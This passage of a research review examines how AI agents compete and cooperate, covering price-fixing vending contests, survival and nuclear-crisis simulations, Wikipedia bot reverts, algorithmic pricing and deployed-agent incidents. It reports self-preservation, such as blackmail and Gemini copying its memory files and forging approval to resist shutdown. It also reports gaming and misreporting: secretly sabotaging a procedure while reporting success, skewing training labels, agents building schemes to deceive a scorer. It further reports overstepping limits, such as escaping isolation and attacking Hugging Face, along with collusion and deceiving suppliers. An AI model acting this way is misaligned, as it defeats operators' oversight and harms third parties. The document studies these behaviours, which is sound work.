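Agents with a common task can also get in each other's way. The researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were poor, but the models differed in how they worked. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and produced conflicting changes, most of which they abandoned. In one run with 80 agents, those based on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and completed few of them. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but each largely kept to its own files, avoiding conflict by dividing the territory much as MacArthur's warblers did. Only agents based on Sonnet 5, a newer model, both shared files and completed most of their changes.

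Dividing up a task can work well when its parts are independent. In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools, specialised and reviewed each other's findings. A group based on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while separate agents, each assigned a different part of the code, found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its discoveries were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces this comparison when discussing a real attack in which agents became more capable by using methods that others had shared, which shows that cooperation among agents can harm outsiders.

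Two more experiments tested how agents judge what others tell them, which matters for rivals that want to negotiate. In the first, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the lies by comparing reports. Mythos 5 got about 85 per cent of its decisions right however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent.

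In the second experiment, four agents worked as a group, and each had some facts that the others lacked. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice, so they could choose correctly only by telling each other what they knew and believing what they were told. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups based on the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

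The agents in these groups had no conflict of interest and gained nothing by keeping a decisive fact to themselves. They may have failed to share it simply because they didn't see that it mattered. If agents often fail to pool information even when they have no reason to hide it, private information may be an even bigger obstacle between rivals than Fearon's model implies.

### Agents that face shutdown

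Other experiments threaten an agent's survival or independence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic placed models from several companies in simulated workplaces where they faced shutdown and replacement, and some blackmailed a user to prevent it. The threat came from people, and the successor took no part in the dispute. The results are therefore evidence of whether agents resist being shut down, but little evidence of how an agent would treat an AI competitor.

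*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress since then against blackmail in Anthropic's models. It also reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested, so some of the earlier improvement may have come from recognising the test.

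Their own work uses an automated auditor that plays the other characters and simulates the agent's surroundings. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began to shut it down, it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make further copies. When told to remove the files, it deleted the visible copy and secretly made another. In a different scenario, the same model read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It installed security procedures without permission and forged a manager's approval.

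The first case concerns survival and the second concerns independence. In both, the model acted against clear signs of what its operators wanted. But these are single transcripts from a search for bad behaviour, so they don't show how common it is. Gemini also saved only its memory files, which couldn't have kept the agent running by themselves.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had models run competing vending machines at the same location. The agents could email each other. Their instructions were to make more profit than the others, with a warning that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. Playing against Opus 4.8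 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start colluding on prices, though it had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

The plan to make a competitor dependent is a clear example of seeking power over a rival, because control of its prices would be worth more than a single profitable sale. The cause of the plan is less clear, because the instructions both threatened shutdown and demanded a higher profit than the competitors', and Andon Labs did not report a version without the threat. An agent told only to earn more than its competitors could have made the same plan. Fable 5 also knew that it was in a simulation and sometimes used this to justify its actions, so it might have been more scrupulous with real customers. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

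### Models that protect other models

In some experiments, models have taken risks on another model's behalf, whereas natural rivals would be indifferent to what happened to each other, or glad to see each other weakened. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated research project that planned to remove certain internal features from a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the project's research agent, believed that this would leave the model unable to say that it no longer consented to its training. Gemini objected, but the project leader overruled it. It then secretly arranged for the procedure to have no effect, reported a success, and confessed only when the leader questioned it directly.

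Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Nine other models from several companies each interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, for instance by pausing the procedure and telling the team. Only one of the other models hid anything, and it did so once. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

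A second experiment gives better evidence of motive because only one sentence of the prompt varied. Models judged whether Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an instruction in each of 18 transcripts. It had refused for ethical reasons in all of them, so the correct answer was always no. One version of the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage such behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help to train the refusals away. A second version said the same about transcripts labelled compliant, and a third left out the consequence. Each judge made 90 decisions under each version.

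| Judge | Wrong labels when honesty would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with the consequence reversed | Wrong labels with no stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% | 18.9% |

Since the transcripts did not change, the stated consequence must have caused most of the wrong labels. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7 per cent, mainly because the model then often declined to give a label. When the researchers instead added an official option to decline, Claude judges mostly took it, but several still gave some wrong labels. Models from other companies rarely mislabelled the transcripts. This doesn't prove they are more reliable, because the researchers chose cases on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

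These results are evidence against the assumption that AIs will be rivals simply because they are separate agents. They are weaker evidence that AIs feel solidarity with each other. Eight of the 18 transcripts concerned the surveillance of citizens, and in those Sonnet 4.6 had refused in order to protect people. The judges seem to have been defending behaviour they approved of, whichever model displayed it. Some Opus 4.8 judges also wrote that the training would change future versions of themselves, which is closer to protecting their own goals than to helping another agent.

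If developers let models like these judges label training data, the models can help decide which dispositions survive training. A model that skews its labels to preserve conduct it likes might also skew them to eliminate conduct it dislikes, which would make it a rival to any agent trained to behave in the disliked way. The experiment could not test this possibility because every transcript showed a refusal that Claude judges were likely to want to keep.

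## Language models in survival, resource and war games

The Claude models that mislabelled transcripts were in no danger themselves, but researchers have also built simulations in which agents compete for food, territory or sales and can lose everything. The prompts in these studies matter as much as the results, because an agent told that it must win already has a motive for rivalry.

### Two agents and no food

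*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 from each piece of food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

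The researchers gave the agents no goal, but the prompt included a warning that they would "die" without energy, an option to "attack and kill", and a count of the steps they had survived. An agent with nothing else to do could easily infer that it was supposed to stay alive.

In one experiment, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps with food available. Those based on GPT-4o shared a lot of energy and occasionally attacked, while those based on GPT-4.1 mini shared little and didn't attack. In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another version of this test, the researchers added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

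| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attackers sometimes apologised to their victims. One wrote, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." As far as a model's own words can show, this was conflict without malice.

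The rules left little room for a deal. An agent that stayed still could live for 20 steps on its own energy, or 40 if it also had its neighbour's. Attacking used no energy, so a peaceful split saved nothing for the two agents to share, and Fearon's bargaining range contained no split that both would prefer to fighting. Killing the neighbour would also only have delayed the attacker's death, since no more food was coming.

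GPT-4o attacked much more often when food disappeared, which is consistent with scarcity causing rivalry. But Masumori and Ikegami also changed the number of agents and their starting energy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. Five of the eight models never attacked, even with no food.

The samples also seem small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but the percentages and the spread of the results fit six per model and version. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap at least that large would arise about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

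In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told a lone agent to collect treasure and warned it that the route crossed a poison zone where it would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had always obeyed when the route was safe, but obeyed in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in obedience as a survival instinct overriding a task, but an agent that expects to die on the way has a reason to stay back even if it cares only about the treasure.

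### A stock that everyone can use up

In a fishery, taking less now leaves more fish for later, whereas energy in the two-agent test could only pass from one agent to the other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource in a fishing, grazing or pollution setting. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each group has five agents based on the same model. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to take and must balance its own consumption and survival against preserving the resource for the group. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and nobody can take anything more.

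Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to a limit of 100. If five agents take 10 tonnes each, 50 remain and the lake refills. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 12. Yet the agents face a five-player prisoner's dilemma, because each can gain by taking more than the others. An agent that takes 12 while the others take 10 gains 2 tonnes at once, and its share of the 4 tonnes lost from the next month's stock is less than 1 tonne.

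Most of the models in the 2024 study used up the resource. Only the most powerful ones ever sustained it, and the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Discussion among the agents was critical to the successes. The researchers also tried reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount, which they called universalisation. Groups with this reminder managed the resource significantly better, which suggests that many agents had overused it because they hadn't worked out the consequences, rather than because they wanted to get ahead of the others.

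When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to groups that had been cooperating, the agents' shares became more unequal, and cooperation sometimes collapsed.

The models of 2024 are now old, but *Worse Together* (2026) found that groups of agents still had trouble managing shared resources. It used different tasks, so it can't show how much newer models have improved at this.

### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

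Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides went through these steps at the same time on every turn:

1. The model assesses the situation, its rival's credibility and its own judgement.
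2. It predicts the rival's next action.
3. It announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. They saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers or ranks. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

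| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Turns on which its action matched its announcement | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents worsened attacks or threats that were already extreme. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and strikes for which he could see the response, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them.

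Claude's deception was selective. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which built its credibility. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records of earlier turns but didn't adapt.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which models did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

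The scoring could more simply explain why the models made no concessions. Territory was zero-sum, so a side that conceded while its rival pressed on would lose ground. The agents had no gains from peace to share and couldn't sign an enforceable treaty. In a real nuclear crisis, both countries have a great deal to lose from war, which is why Schelling thought they had so much to bargain over. Payne's game did wear down both sides' forces, but it still had a winner. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of what these models would do if peace benefited them.

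The scenarios also pushed the models towards fighting. Payne told them in one scenario that backing down would cause their allies to defect, and in another that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini made its deliberate choice of all-out war in the second scenario. An agent in the earlier stag hunt had to judge how likely its rival was to hold back, but here Payne had already told each side in the prompt that the other was about to strike.

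GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. Its escalation typically peaked at moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games against other models. When there was a deadline, it typically peaked close to an ultimatum threatening total war and won three-quarters of its games. In one deadline game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out, when Gemini had predicted only a conventional offensive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The scenarios with deadlines included a threatened first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, so they also had higher stakes.

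Models behaved very differently in the same scenario. When the scenario involved wavering allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in conflict scenarios simpler than Payne's. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne's study has no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under his rules.

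### Dilemmas that repeat

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied a simpler contest, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told the models these payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. They instructed the models to maximise their total score but did not tell them to beat anyone.

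In most of the seven tournaments, the models played against each other and ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase, and weak ones disappeared. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
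|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's change of behaviour makes sense. If the chance of a match ending after each round is 25 per cent, the match lasts four rounds on average. Against an opponent that cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the match, you can expect about 12 points from cooperating throughout and 8 from defecting throughout. If the chance is 75 per cent, you can expect 4 points from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting. Defecting earns more points on average when the match is more likely than not to end after each round.

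GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out by the third phase of the tournament with the shortest matches, while Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16 out of 24. The two models' average scores across the tournament were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, but selection favored agents that outscored the rest of the current population. Gemini did well at first by exploiting cooperators, but later few cooperators remained.

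In the last tournament, the researchers put Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku in a population with only two other strategies, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. All three models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Even a model that will exploit others in some conditions can therefore cooperate with them when they are likely to meet again. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, so small differences in survival could be due to luck.

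### Vending machines side by side

Andon Labs' vending-machine contest, described earlier, is closer to ordinary business. In July 2026 the company had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete over a simulated year. Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew their competitors were AIs but not which ones, and that they could complain to management, which never intervened.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost them $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

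If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes about 22 cents for every bottle the group sells. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every customer makes 64 cents, almost three times as much. But the advantage lasts only until the others respond (Sol's gain on water lasted about a day), and the undercutter loses the chance of a stable high price for the rest of the year.

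Opus 5 joined or proposed price-fixing in all six games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus abandoned one deal with Kimi and said nothing about it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut it. Without being asked, Opus also began selling goods wholesale to its rivals. It offered discounts only to those that kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. Like Fable 5's earlier plan to make a competitor dependent, this was an attempt to gain power over rivals in order to profit.

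Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the latest contest, none of the three models colluded in any of the four games, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

| Model | Average final balance when alone | Average final balance when competing |
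|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

On average, the models ended the year with 22 per cent less money when they competed. Some of that money went to customers through lower prices, so not all of the loss is a cost of conflict in Fearon's sense.

### What makes conflict more or less likely

Each study changes many things at once, and none of them tests scarcity, communication, repetition and model generation together. Some comparisons are still possible.

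Scarcity made GPT-4o more violent, but whether restraint can increase the total gains available seems at least as important. Fishers who catch less now have more fish next month, and sellers who compete less on price have higher margins. The starving agents had no similar way to gain from peace, and neither did Payne's nuclear powers. Agents also have to notice that restraint benefits them, which many of those in GovSim didn't until someone told them.

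Communication helped in the fishery and made price-fixing possible in the vending contest, because the agents in both could gain by coordinating. It had much less effect in the crisis games, where the sides had opposed interests and lost nothing by making an announcement, as Fearon's model predicts for cheap talk. Some of the starving agents used their messages only to announce an attack. Agents can also cooperate without communicating, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment did when they matched each other's prices.

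*Repetition* encourages cooperation when agents expect to meet again and can punish a defector. A known last turn removes the threat of punishment, which may partly explain why GPT-5.2 waited until the end of a game to strike. But repetition alone isn't enough, since Opus 5 broke its agreements even though the vending machines ran side by side for a year. Perhaps it thought its rivals would keep dealing with it, or it wasn't looking far ahead.

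Behaviour shows no simple trend across *model generations*. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 63 per cent in an older version to 85 per cent in a newer one. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, Futurism reported in February 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels, no deception and lower earnings. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that cartels and deception returned with Fable 5, which also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 5 fixed prices in every game, and Opus 5.5 in none. Because a cartel needs at least one willing partner, differences between the rivals these models faced could explain some of the change in behaviour.

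### Role-play, training data and wording

These models may have been acting out stories. Payne's prompts describe one leader as cautious and image-conscious and the other as cunning, unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. When Claude played the second leader, it called its reputation for unpredictability an advantage, but that reputation came from the prompt.

Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that identical prompts produced very different behaviour. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it can't show how much of their shared behaviour came from the prompt, because they all received the same one. If every model uses nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation and warns against weakness, rotating the roles won't reveal whether they would also use them in a game that did neither.

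Language models may play these games from memory, because their training data includes Cold War strategy, survival stories and a large literature on the prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorised answers less useful by varying how long matches lasted, including an opponent that moved at random, and having models play each other. They also report that in the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini once miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated for that reason, which suggests that its reasoning affected its move. But a model could have learned from the same literature that defection is the better strategy in short games, so adapting to the length of a match doesn't prove that it worked this out for itself. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour, because an agent could strike first whether it worked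 out that strategy itself or learned it from strategists in its training data.

Models' awareness that they are in a simulation is harder to deal with. The vending-machine models knew that their customers weren't real. Andon Labs also considers its results individual observations, too few to rank the models' trustworthiness with confidence. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. There is evidence that suppressing a model's signs of test awareness can increase blackmail. Researchers could use the same method to study these contests, but nobody appears to have tried it.

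Masumori and Ikegami found in preliminary trials that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" made little difference. Adding a single sentence about a game, however, apparently reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five in six trials to one in six, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without it. They take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct, since it faded when survival was only part of a game. It could equally mean that the original prompt read like the start of a survival story and the extra sentence turned it into a different kind of story.

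A better test would keep the story the same and change the payoffs. For example, Payne could give both countries points for every turn without fighting and see whether the models began to make concessions. If they did, the original scoring would explain much of their aggression; otherwise, the cause would have to be the models or the story.

A motive that comes from the prompt isn't always a flaw in the experiment, because a company that wants to beat its competitors may well tell its agent to do so. For those competitors, how the agent behaves under that instruction matters more than what it would have wanted without it.

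## Conflict and cooperation among deployed software agents

Automated agents have encountered each other outside experiments for more than twenty years. Most have been simple programs that follow fixed rules and can't consider what another program is for. Agents built on language models can, but the record of their encounters is much shorter. Nobody designed the encounters below to test rivalry, so the results don't depend on a prompt about war or starvation. However, people have to infer afterwards what the agents were doing and why.

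### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia volunteers use bots, simple programs with their own accounts, for repetitive jobs such as correcting links and removing vandalism. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They treated a *revert*, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version, as a sign of disagreement. Over the ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. But bots also made far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts.

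Reverts between bots were typically a month apart, and some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. Bots were also more likely than humans to revert an editor that had reverted them. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, co-author Taha Yasseri said that the bots were not competing and all aimed to improve the encyclopedia. So even if every revert was a disagreement, the study found what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, not a contest for resources.

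Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of the reverts between bots were conflicts. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years. They collected these reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and investigated what the bots had been doing.

In one supposed fight, two bots running the same code were each repairing a redirect after a human had renamed an article. A redirect is a page that forwards readers from one title to another. In February 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back, which was recorded as a revert of Xqbot's edit.

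Some routine jobs require bots to revert each other, as GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* points out. For instance, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. In the largest such episode, in March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links between its language editions to a central database, and Addbot was deleting the old links with the community's approval.

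Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the summaries that bots leave with their edits, then checked samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of the 561,936 reverts between bots on articles. At most 4 per cent involved conflict. A closer estimate was about 0.5 per cent, counting only reverts that had no known routine purpose, happened within 180 days, and were part of a repeated exchange between the same two bots on the same page.

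The two studies also counted exchanges differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across pages over time, while Geiger and Halfaker followed each pair on each page. Two bots that tidy thousands of articles will sometimes undo each other's edits on different pages, which over several years can look like a long, evenly matched fight. When exchanges were counted page by page, 93.9 per cent of the reverts received no reply.

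The replication also covers a different period, which includes Addbot's clean-up. The clean-up added many harmless reverts, so the share of conflict between 2001 and 2010 may have been somewhat higher than 0.5 per cent. A higher share still wouldn't support the original interpretation, because Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between languages.

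### The fights that were real

A few pairs of bots did work against each other, for several different reasons.

| Bots | What they disagreed about | Cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | The format of links in lists of mathematicians and topics | Their developers had written incompatible rules without noticing | A developer changed the code after more than two years |
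| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | References in 15 articles | A bug made CyberBot II delete text it was supposed to repair | The developer fixed the bug after 396 reverts |
| RussBot and Cydebot | The name of a category | An administrator updated one bot's instructions but not the other's | RussBot's developer noticed and corrected the instructions |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Whether an index should link to redirects | The people behind the bots disagreed | Editors debated for two months and agreed on separate lists |

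Only the last of these began as a disagreement between people. Geiger and Halfaker therefore argue that researchers should study a bot together with its developer, because the code alone doesn't show whether anyone wanted the conflict.

They found only fights that Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled. Editors can do this because a bot needs approval for each task, its developer must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block it. This oversight resembles the operator's role in the data centre, and it worked partly because the bots were slow. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II took four days to make 41 reverts on one page, their most intense series. The Claude agents that jammed a queue in Anthropic's experiment sent up to 30 requests a second, which would leave a human administrator much less time to step in.

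Treating every revert between bots as conflict would have been wrong at least 96% of the time, and the same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. Suppose a log shows that A deleted 500 of B's files. A may have been attacking B, or clearing out temporary files as the operator had asked. To find out, an investigator would need A's instructions, and would want to know whether B restored the files and A then deleted them again. An agent's own description of its actions isn't enough, because it can be wrong. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described its edits as rescuing references while it was deleting them.

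### Prices that ran away and prices that stayed high

No money was at stake between Wikipedia's bots, but sellers have long used simple programs to compete on price. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to undercut it slightly. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Eisen suspected that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if anyone placed an order.

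Each round of updates multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before someone apparently intervened and the prices fell to little more than $100. Each rule was sensible if the other seller's price stayed fixed, but together the rules had no equilibrium at any price above zero. Neither program was designed to harm the other, and neither seller could have gained from a price that nobody would pay.

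Other pricing programs settle on stable prices, which may leave customers worse off. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Among stations with local competitors, profit margins rose by about 9 per cent on average after a station adopted the software. Where a town or district had only two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had switched, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

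Quick reactions can keep prices high by making price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €80 an hour until the other matches the cut, after which each earns €40. If the rival's software responds in five minutes, the first station gains €2.50 and then loses €10 an hour, so its gain is gone 20 minutes after the cut. If the rival takes 12 hours to respond, the first station gains €360, which takes another 36 hours to lose.

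The high price is then an equilibrium, and a fairly robust one as long as both stations keep watching each other. The stations avoid a price war, but drivers pay more than they would if the stations undercut each other. Similarly, if a data centre auctioned its capacity, A and B could both save money by bidding low, at the owner's expense. Whether a stable arrangement among agents is good for other people depends on whether those people were benefiting from the agents' rivalry.

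Assad and colleagues also had to infer from records which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Better demand prediction alone seems unlikely to explain the rise in margins, because stations without a local competitor would have benefited from it too, and their margins did not rise.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

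In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed language-model agents in a live setting for two weeks in February 2026. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. The agents had email accounts and long-term memory, and could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them misbehave.

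In some cases an unsafe practice spread from one agent to another, and in others agents shared libellous claims with each other. Contact between agents can therefore spread a fault even when none of them is trying to gain anything. Among rivals, an agent might pick up a hostile habit, or a false accusation against a third agent, from another agent that has no conflict of its own.

The summary of the results includes no contest between agents for resources. This is weak evidence that such agents are peaceful, because each had its own virtual machine and storage and so had little to compete for. Humans also started most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead.

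People could also steer agents they didn't own. One researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a secret from its owner, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset the whole account and lost access to its mail. If similar pressure had led Ash to damage another agent's files, the log would have looked like a conflict between agents, even though the idea came from a human who owned neither. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures could happen, so their study can't show how common they are.

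### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

A much larger encounter took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's own technical report drew partly on their work, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

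OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But some 30 to 40 per cent of the tests may be impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. One agent found it could leave messages for the others in a shared software store, and asked for help there. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. Roughly 95 per cent of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

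Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any of their tests. They didn't rely on it, because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records and reject an answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. They built several large projects to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Comments on the forum LessWrong about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

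### Why these agents helped each other

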